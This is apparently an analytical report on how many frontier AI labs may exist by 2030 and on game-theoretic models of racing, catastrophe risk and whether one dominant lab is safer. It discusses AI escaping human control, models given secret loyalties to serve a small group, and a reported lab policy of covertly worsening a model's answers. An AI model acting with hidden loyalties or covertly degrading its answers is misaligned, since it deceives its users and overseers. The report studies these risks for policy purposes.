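These scenarios are inferences from the evidence above, not published forecasts. A company counts as a frontier lab here if its best model is at most about six months behind the best in the world. The leader's share is its share of revenue among companies that sell their own models. Anthropic's share was roughly 40 to 46 percent in the third quarter of 2026, if Google earned $5–10 billion from Gemini.

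| Condition | Frontier labs in 2030 | Leader's share | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research costs keep rising as fast as sales | 3 to 6 | 35–50% | Leading labs' research spending grows at least as fast as revenue for two years, and one of the five American contenders merges or gives up |
| AI-run research compounds, and the best models stay private | 1 or 2 | Over 70% | The leader's advantage widens over three generations of models, to more than a year |
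| Research costs level off, and followers keep copying quickly | 8 to 15 | 15–30% | Open-weight models stay within three months of the frontier for a year, and leading labs' margins fall below 50% |

The range for rising research costs assumes that the number of labs stays about the same, with perhaps one more that survives on government money. The range for level costs is based on the entry formula, which gives about ten labs if the market quadruples.

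Rising research costs seem the most likely scenario because they fit both the labs' current spending and the history of memory chips and airliners. A reasonable forecast would be about 60 percent for that scenario, 15 percent for one or two surviving labs and 25 percent for a larger group, but the data could support quite different numbers. A sharp fall in investment before 2030 would reduce the number of labs in all three scenarios.

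The dates are probably less reliable than the mechanisms. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two labs passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario with an unusually fast timeline, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

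Todd's own forecast for frontier revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high, so the errors may not all be in the same direction. The forecasts Todd discusses were about capabilities, revenue and adoption, not the number of labs, so they give no reason to prefer one scenario to another. But they suggest that whichever scenario is right could arrive well before 2030.

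## Formal models of racing with few or many labs

In most formal models of an AI race, adding labs raises the risk of catastrophe. In one model, the risk is highest with two labs and falls as more enter. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what a new lab adds to the danger and what it takes from the other labs.

In all of these models, a lab keeps the gains from speed but bears only part of the risk it adds. Suppose a shortcut would earn a lab $10 billion and add 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy it and two other labs, each worth $500 billion. The lab's expected loss is $5 billion, so it takes the shortcut, although the three labs together expect to lose $15 billion. The lab also doesn't count harm to anyone outside the three labs.

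Researchers usually solve such a model by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own choice.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, m, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins the race. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping every precaution, so shortcuts matter much more when m is 2 than when m is 10.

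The last parameter is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team with safety level s lowers it by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the gain is d × s × e/m. But one of n equal teams would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk, at a cost of d/n. The gain and the cost are equal when s = m/(e × n), which gives:

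risk of disaster = 1 − m ÷ (e × n), or zero if that is negative

Halving the enmity between teams therefore reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 1, they give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, m = 2 | Five teams, m = 2 | Two teams, m = 10 | Five teams, m = 10 |
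|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team's skill is public, the best team cuts its precautions only as much as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up, and with more teams the runner-up tends to be closer in skill. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill affects who wins much more than cutting precautions does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

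Information usually raises the risk too, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when shortcuts matter a great deal and enmity is low. With two teams and both m and e at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own skill, 67 percent when each knows both teams' skills, and 50 percent when neither knows even its own.

Real labs can't choose not to know their own abilities, and they test one another's models as soon as those models are released. The public case is therefore the closest to frontier AI, at least for released models, and in that case adding teams always increases the risk.

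### A fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety slows a team down but costs no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The labs are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed makes a lab more likely to build AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

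If the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more labs shifts spending towards speed. Suppose two labs have $50 billion each and spend 60 percent of it on speed, which leaves each with $20 billion for safety. If ten labs had $10 billion each and spent 80 percent on speed, the industry would spend $80 billion on speed instead of $60 billion, and the winner would have only $2 billion for safety. AGI would arrive sooner and would be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

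The model also has a critical number of labs, above which labs keep racing even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Suppose, for example, that the winner gains 100 if all goes well, every lab loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so every lab would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a lab that stays out while a rival builds it expects −90, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, presents this as a possible reason why some AI executives warn about the technology while hurrying to build it.

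The critical number also determines whether extra resources make labs safer. More resources per lab always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also reduce the chance that it ends in catastrophe, because a lab has good reason to spend some of them on protecting its success. Above that number, they make a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market of very few labs and reduce it in a crowded one. To use this result, a government would need to know whether the number of labs today is above or below the critical number, which depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts dispute that likelihood.

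Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can lower the risk in some circumstances, and so can a new public lab if it is cautious enough. Although the public lab adds a competitor, its slower pace would give private labs a reason to slow down as well.

Labs might also have an honest reason to ask for regulation, because a common rule would let each of them spend more on safety without falling behind. The charge that large labs want rules to keep out smaller ones could still be true, since labs could have both motives.

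The assumption of a fixed pool is more doubtful. Elon Musk brought new money into the industry when he founded xAI, and Amazon pays for its own models. Chips could become a fixed pool for a while, but probably only if the leading labs used far more of the world's supply than they did at the end of 2025.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power. The race runs through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and capability research. A lab that moves more slowly knows more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous level of capability.

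Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the small risks run each month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−hazard), so a total hazard of 0.01 means about a 1 percent chance, and a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

A lab compares the hazard it would remove by waiting a month with what it would lose. Let V be the hazard removed if every lab waits. In the main version of the model, each of N labs carries an equal part of the danger, so one lab that waits alone removes only V/N. It loses in two ways:

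- Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
- It is less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. This costs it k(N − 1)p/N of its expected value, where k is the reward for arriving early and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The lab therefore waits only if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that a month's delay has to clear:

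V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, k at 7.5 percent and p at one half. The hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. For a single lab, a month's delay lowers its chance of the prize by 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 2.5 percent.

Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the hurdle is r, or 0.25 percent, while a racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high. The common rule's hurdle is lower because all the labs arrive together, so none loses its place, and because they count the whole danger instead of a third of it.

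Gan varies the number of labs while keeping the prize at three times the value each lab has without it. The prize's share, p, is then 0.6 for two labs, 0.5 for three and 0.43 for four.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
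| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Four labs already spend everything except the 5 percent reserved for safety, so a fifth makes no difference.

#### How much the inputs matter

These inputs, including the 75 percent risk for three labs, are illustrative. Gan took that figure and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose k so that three labs would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how the risk would change with the number of labs if this starting point were right, but it can't be used to estimate how dangerous a three-lab race is.

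Gan also tried a starting risk of 25 percent. The racing hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

The prize for arriving early also explains less of the race when the starting risk is lower. In the main case, removing that prize would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the prize but making each lab count all the danger from its own research would cut it to 33 percent, so neither the prize nor the uncounted danger alone produces a race this fast. On average, Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule to the prize in the main case, but only 44 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent.

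The method stops working when the starting risk is below about 12 percent. Labs would then exceed the assumed speed even without a prize, because they are impatient and each ignores part of the danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable.

The degree to which competition is winner-take-all can matter as much as the number of labs. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If arriving early were half as valuable, the risk with three labs would be 49 percent, slightly lower than with two labs in the main case. Many businesses now switch easily between labs, which probably reduces the reward for arriving first. A market with more labs and easy switching could therefore be safer than one with fewer labs and strong lock-in.

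The common rule in the table is also extreme. Labs would have to almost stop capability research and stretch 18 months of progress to nearly six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would fall much less, to 47 percent.

### What a new lab adds to the danger

The main version of Gan's model assumes that the industry's total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each new lab makes the others responsible for a smaller share of it. This assumption helps isolate incentives, but a new lab probably adds some danger, for example by building another powerful model that might escape control.

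In Gan's alternative version, each lab poses the same danger regardless of how many rivals it has, so new entrants don't make a lab care less about its own risk. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is about 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. With more than three labs, each has a reason to go slightly slower, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what it stands to gain. In Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, total risk still rises with each added lab because there are more sources of danger.

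*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about total risk from the fixed-pool model. In Polborn's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least cautious developer. Five labs with the same restrictions are no more dangerous than one, because the same threshold applies to all of them.

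More rivals then make recklessness less attractive, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. Developers still fear catastrophe about as much, since dying is just as bad for them whether they have one rival or nine. The risk is highest with two competitors and lowest with a single developer.

In Polborn's numerical example, the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. When a 1 percent advantage in strength improves a developer's odds of winning by about 3 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two developers, 6.1 percent with three and 4.5 percent with five. When the same advantage improves the odds by about 35 percent, the risks are 42, 39 and 32 percent. These are the best outcomes available. If everyone else drops all restrictions, each developer does best to drop its own too.

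The comparison assumes that newcomers value winning no more than existing developers do. Only the most reckless developer's preferences matter, so entry is dangerous if a newcomer is keener to win. In the example with the weaker competitive advantage, if one of the five developers values winning three times as much as the others, the risk rises from 4.5 to 12 percent, well above the figure for two ordinary rivals. A larger group is more likely to include such a developer, so even in this model thirty labs may be worse than three.

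### One lab's restraint, audits and open research

Whatever the number of labs, one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule does. Gan considered three labs, one of which cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, 27 percent of the reduction that would come from applying the same limit to all three.

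When one lab slows down, its rivals may even speed up. In Gan's model of N labs, a small slowdown by one lab encourages the others to slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab has without it. With Gan's prize of three times that value, a small slowdown leads the other lab to slow down in a market of two, has no effect on rivals in a market of three, and gives them a reason to speed up in a market of four or more. This makes leading by example more promising in a concentrated market.

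UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the fixed-pool model. If one lab convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be believable because a lab that could quietly speed up again would have a strong incentive to do so.

Safety audits can make the race less deadly even if they don't slow it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 calls for audits but sets no speed limit, so each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. Suppose audits led every lab to raise its share of computing for safety from 5 to 25 percent. In Gan's model, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. A common rule could cut the risk to 4 percent with the same safety effort, but the audits would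 still reduce it more than near-total restraint by one lab.

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. With 25 percent more safety knowledge each month, the risk would fall to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent.

Open research, by contrast, slows labs down. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no reward for arriving early. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so each would bear its full share of the danger it created. The labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule.

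Publication in practice falls well short of this. Labs delay releases and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Open-weight models don't meet the condition either, because a company can release a trained model without revealing how to build a better one. Gan also treats the catastrophe as AI escaping human control, so the model leaves out the danger of someone deliberately misusing published work.

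### When two labs can pace without a government

In the models so far, labs choose their speed once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than a racing firm's speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can occur that would end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

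Each firm's profit grows at rate a for every unit of its own progress and falls at rate b for every unit of its rival's. If the hazard is the same wherever capability is ahead of safety, what happens depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

| Hazard during a race | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | The firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing can last |
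| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing can last, but permanent racing cannot |

Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Each firm's profit then grows by 5 percent a year if both pace and by 10 percent if both race. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by pacing if the yearly hazard is above 5 percent.

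That isn't enough to guarantee pacing. If a rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows to the speed of safety gives up half of its 20 percent growth, so it still prefers racing unless the hazard is above 10 percent. Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In this range, communication and trust could determine whether they pace, without any change in law.

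The two firms keep to the safe pace because each knows that if it races, the other will then race too. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all make the safe pace easier to sustain. The firms care only about lost profits, so they would keep to the safe pace in more cases if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

Pacing is harder when firms are unequal. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up while the leader slows down or waits, so a leader that wants to pace must accept losing its lead. If safety research is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting and keeps racing.

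#### Hidden progress

Labs often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the time a firm builds a model and the time its rival sees it. If the delay is one year and safety advances at half speed, a firm that cheats gains six months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

The firms can't pace when the hazard is low, even with full openness, but they can pace despite any delay when it is high enough. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, with profits discounted at 15 percent a year, the delay can be about one year at a hazard of 5.5 percent and nearly five years at 7 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work in the labs.

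This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually increases the danger. The results differ because teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut its precautions. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use the information to detect cheating. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch their rivals closely, so the case for openness is stronger for them, provided they have some reason to pace themselves.

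Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results don't show how the number of labs affects pacing. Pacing would probably be harder to sustain with more labs, because there would be more places to hide progress and a lab that broke away could win customers from more rivals.

#### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Higher risk makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it doesn't deter two rivals at all, because each suffers the catastrophe whichever of them causes it. In the earlier example with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, a lab expects −20 if it builds AGI first and −90 if its rival does, so being first is worth 70. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the two figures would be −830 and −900, and being first would still be worth 70.

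This depends on the rival going ahead whatever the lab does, because waiting then gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe. If the rival would slow down in response, as in a pacing equilibrium, waiting does reduce the risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found restraint could be stable if players agree on it before the race starts and the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the value of being first.

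Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. That is far from true of today's market, where Anthropic overtook OpenAI and both kept growing, but it may become true if AI gives its first developer lasting military or economic dominance. Tan proposes making labs liable for the damage to everyone or having the winner share its prize. Sharing would make second place less bad, which removes the reason to hurry even if nobody can agree on a speed limit.

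### Which assumptions decide the result

Leaving aside the models that have only two players, the effect of more labs depends on these assumptions:

| Model | What a new lab does | Effect of more labs on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Tends to bring the runner-up closer to the leader | Higher, except in some cases where teams know only their own skill |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Takes a share of fixed resources | Higher |
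| Gan, with total danger fixed at a given speed | Reduces the part of the danger that each lab counts | Higher |
| Gan, with each lab's danger fixed | Brings its own danger | Higher in the cases calculated, though each lab may slow down |
| Polborn | Makes a small advantage less likely to win | Lower, unless the new lab is more reckless |

Gan and Polborn reach different conclusions, but in both models a head start improves a lab's chances less when it has more rivals. In Gan's model, a month's head start adds 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning with two labs, 1.7 with three and 1.4 with four. In the main version of that model, however, the share of the danger that each lab takes into account falls faster, from a half to a third to a quarter. In Polborn's model, by contrast, developers always face the full risk of pushing beyond the others, and what they stand to lose, such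 as their lives, doesn't shrink when the market is divided among more developers.

How much another lab adds to the total risk therefore depends largely on whether the labs' dangers are separate or shared. If all labs train models in similar ways, a level of capability that is unsafe for one is probably unsafe for all, and a fifth lab at that level adds little risk. But a security failure or a badly supervised training run happens at one lab, and more labs mean more chances for it. Frontier AI has both kinds of danger, so another lab at the frontier seems more likely than not to raise the total risk. It is much less certain that another lab makes each existing lab more reckless.

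None of these models has been fitted to data on how labs choose between speed and safety, so their percentages are not forecasts. Most also treat the labs as equals, which probably overstates how much the number of labs matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, the winner's precautions depend only on its lead over the runner-up, so two evenly matched leaders would race just as hard with ten followers as with none, as long as no follower came close enough to challenge them.

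## Arguments for and against a single dominant lab

Theft, politics and the people who depend on a lab's products are central to the debate over whether one lab would be safer than several, but formal models of racing mostly leave them out. One lab could dominate by winning the market, or a government could create a single project by merging the labs or closing all but one. A lab that wins the market would probably still have competitors a few months behind, but a government project might not.

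Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central control. The most systematic comparison of the arguments is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

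### Less racing and a longer lead

The simplest argument for a single lab is that no domestic rival would pressure it to rush. If it were also well ahead of foreign labs, it could use part of that lead for safety work. A lab with a 12-month lead could stop for six months to test its strongest model and still be six months ahead. A merger would also pool the labs' chips, which might lengthen the lead. Faster American development now could therefore allow slower development later, when AI is close to superintelligence and safety work matters most.

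Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller benefit. Teams inside one project could still race each other, and regulation might restrain several labs without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because labs examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. That condition is hard to meet, because customers can tell whether a model is unreliable but can hardly tell whether it might one day escape human control.

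A lab with a lead may also be unwilling to use it to pause. If the government had created the project to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically difficult. The lead might not grow much either, since a merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A commenter on the essay added that a single project would probably be run less well than the best of several competing labs.

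The prospect of a single winner could also intensify the race between labs. Suppose five labs each earn $20 billion a year, and everyone expects one to take the whole market and earn $200 billion a year. A lab that raises its chance of winning from 20 to 25 percent gains an expected $10 billion a year, half its current profit. A merger that gave every lab's owners a share could avoid this contest, but people would then compete to control the merged lab. The essay *ai centralization and the one ring* warns that such an organisation might attract people who want power.

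### Theft and regulation

Fewer labs would mean fewer places from which to steal a model. If each of five labs independently has a 10 percent chance a year of losing its best model to thieves, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10 percent for a single lab with the same defences. A single lab could probably also get more help from government security agencies.

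A single lab would be a more valuable target, however, so it would face stronger and earlier attacks. Some weaknesses also grow with the total number of employees and buildings, regardless of how many companies they belong to. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to try. The government could instead provide strong security to several labs or require them to have it.

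If one lab dominated, a regulator would have only one company to inspect, but it would depend on that company for information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that developers know things about their training data, safety problems and internal tests that outsiders don't. With several labs, a regulator can ask one to assess another's claims. It can also suspend one lab while the others serve that lab's customers. A government that relied on a single lab for its hospitals and armed forces would find it hard to suspend that lab.

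Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen with several labs too, although a rival may then have an interest in complaining about it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticises the White House accord, which several competing companies signed, because it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a similar concern in Europe, where regulators need the expertise and infrastructure of the companies they regulate.

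### Concentration of power

Competing labs have a strong reason to sell their best models quickly and cheaply, while a single dominant lab could keep its strongest systems for itself. It could also give them secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve their developers or a small group, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. Davidson and Hadshar write that, in the worst case, a small group could use such systems to seize permanent control of the government. They acknowledge that fierce competition might also make secret loyalties easier to install, because it gives a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks.

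Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more gradual route from market power to political power. Governments that want growth and fear foreign competition give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become part of the national security system. They can then pressure a country or a business by cutting off the AI it depends on.

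Carvalho presents a single dominant lab as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. Its likelihood depends on how hard the leading labs are to catch, and followers have stayed within months of the frontier, which makes it less likely for now. But Carvalho also describes a danger that has little to do with the number of labs, so competition between them is only a partial protection. If AI and robots could replace most workers and soldiers, political and economic elites would have less reason to educate the public or share power with it.

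Consumers could also become dependent on one company. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that a few companies could control the agents people use to make bookings and compare insurance. Even a well-meaning monopolist would leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill. According to *ai centralization and the one ring*, power corrupts mainly because powerful people no longer have to respond to others. The essay is deliberately one-sided but concedes that decentralised development might make high safety standards harder to maintain.

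Some designs would limit the power of a single project. For example, it could be allowed only to train and test the basic models, and be required to share them with many companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several labs could continue, but each would need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that rules alone could restrain a single project, because it could ignore them once it was powerful enough, whereas competing labs must sell their models to survive. They think good design matters more than whether there is one project or several.

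They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable, arguing that a second has a reason to enter if revenue is more than double the cost of training. This is too optimistic, because a price war could cut the two projects' combined revenue below their combined costs.

### When one fault affects everyone

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts a whole system. For instance, a security flaw in a dominant model could expose banks and government agencies to attack at the same time. A few companies would also make decisions that affect many organisations at once, and governments or companies could manipulate or censor people through a widely used model.

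*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies this argument to British finance, where regulators already worry about dependence on a few cloud and AI suppliers. Each bank may sensibly choose the best model, but it can't see how many others rely on the same one.

Suppose any model has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault each year. If all customers use the same model, a fault affects all of them. If they divide equally among five models with unrelated faults, the chance of at least one fault rises to about 5 percent, but each fault affects only a fifth of customers. The expected number of affected customers is the same in both cases. However, a fault that hits every hospital at once usually does more damage than five separate faults that each hit a fifth of them, because patients can't go elsewhere.

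Faults in different developers' models are not fully independent. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that these models may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities. The number of labs also matters less than the number of models customers use. A hospital could keep an older open-weight model as a backup even if only one frontier lab existed. The first *International AI Safety Report* found no established method for predicting how an AI failure would spread, so nobody can say how much protection a given number of suppliers provides.

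If a single AI escaping human control could harm everyone, dividing customers among five labs wouldn't protect anyone from that harm, and each lab may add another chance of an escape. Having only one lab could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of an AI, even though it could increase the risk of widespread outages.

### How foreign governments might respond

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of such a race assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If they are right, a rival government has good reason to stop the project through sabotage or a limited attack. Better security would help the United States keep its lead by preventing China from stealing the research, but it would also make an attack look more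 attractive.

Winning the race would bring other dangers. A system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. If they kept control, they would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. These are their illustrative payoffs for one country:

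| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspections wouldn't have to be very reliable.

The result depends on how dangerous governments think a race is. A government less worried about the dangers might value winning alone at 8 and a mutual race at 5, and would then cooperate only if it were more than 71 percent sure that its rival would too. If it valued winning alone above 10, the value of mutual cooperation, it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation is therefore strongest if governments share their view of the dangers.

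Their argument applies most directly to a government project. A company that won the market through ordinary sales might alarm foreign governments less, at least until it began working closely with the military. Davidson and Hadshar expect that a merger of American labs would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal models, but they acknowledge that China might lack the computing power to keep pace.

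### Merging competitors without merging the supply chain

AI development can also be concentrated without one company controlling the whole process. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical supply chain with one company at each of five stages (chips, operating systems, training data, base models and final adaptation). None has a direct competitor, so there is no race. Because each company depends on the others, any one that became alarmed could slow the rest down.

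If five companies each owned one stage and had an independent 30 percent chance of being cautious enough to act, the chance that at least one would act would be 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). If a single company owned all five stages, the chance would be 30 percent. AI Impacts doubts that any one of the five could stop development completely. A company able to slow the others for safety could also threaten to do so to raise its prices.

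Today's supply chain partly matches this description, since ASML and TSMC each dominate a stage that labs depend on. But Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models, so a cautious supplier would find it harder to slow down.

AI Impacts notes that antitrust law usually treats mergers between competitors as more harmful than mergers along a supply chain. That makes sense when faster progress is good, but not when the technology could cause a catastrophe. Goldstein and Salib put more weight on progress. They oppose letting one AI company dominate as a regulated utility because even experts can't predict which research will succeed, so many companies need to make large bets. Their argument also applies to safety research, since a single lab might take fewer risks with capabilities but also try fewer ways of controlling AI.

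### The case for a public research commons

Outside researchers could find mistakes that a dominant lab misses. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski proposed that universities, companies and governments build a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power and talent to work at the frontier. "Safety is error correction," Konwinski writes, citing medicine and aviation as fields that improved because people could openly challenge one another's assumptions.

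The essay's main example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected that the company assumed it had the right to make the decision. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, pgasawa makes a related objection to existing outside evaluations, in which labs still decide who gets access and how much of the results to publish.

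A commons would need public and philanthropic money, and Konwinski accepts that it could not match the largest labs' budgets. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a publicly funded lab would win a race for the frontier, because it would compete for the same scarce engineers and chips. They would support one with a goal that companies neglect. Safety research could be one such goal. But a commons that gave many people access to dangerous capabilities would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse, so the proposal is more convincing for checking and studying frontier models than for releasing them.

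### Reaching, keeping and judging an agreement

People who argue for fewer labs often conflate three questions: whether the labs would agree more easily, whether they would keep their agreements, and whether those agreements would be good for everyone else.

Safety rules would probably be easier to agree on with fewer labs. If each lab independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a common rule, all of them would accept it 73 percent of the time with three labs, 35 percent with ten and 4 percent with thirty. Real decisions are not independent, because many labs might accept a rule if their main rivals did. The number of labs would then matter less than whether an important one refused. A single American lab would need no agreement at home but would still need one with foreign developers.

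Whether a lab keeps an agreement depends on what it gains by cheating and whether others would notice. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, and that labs risk losing customers to less cautious rivals when they delay a release. Fewer labs are easier to watch, and a single lab would have less commercial reason to break a promise, but no domestic rival could expose it or retaliate.

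Katzke and Futerman expect that governments could verify an international agreement because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres. They acknowledge that more efficient training methods could make verification harder, a problem backslashN also raised about rules based on monitoring the largest computer clusters.

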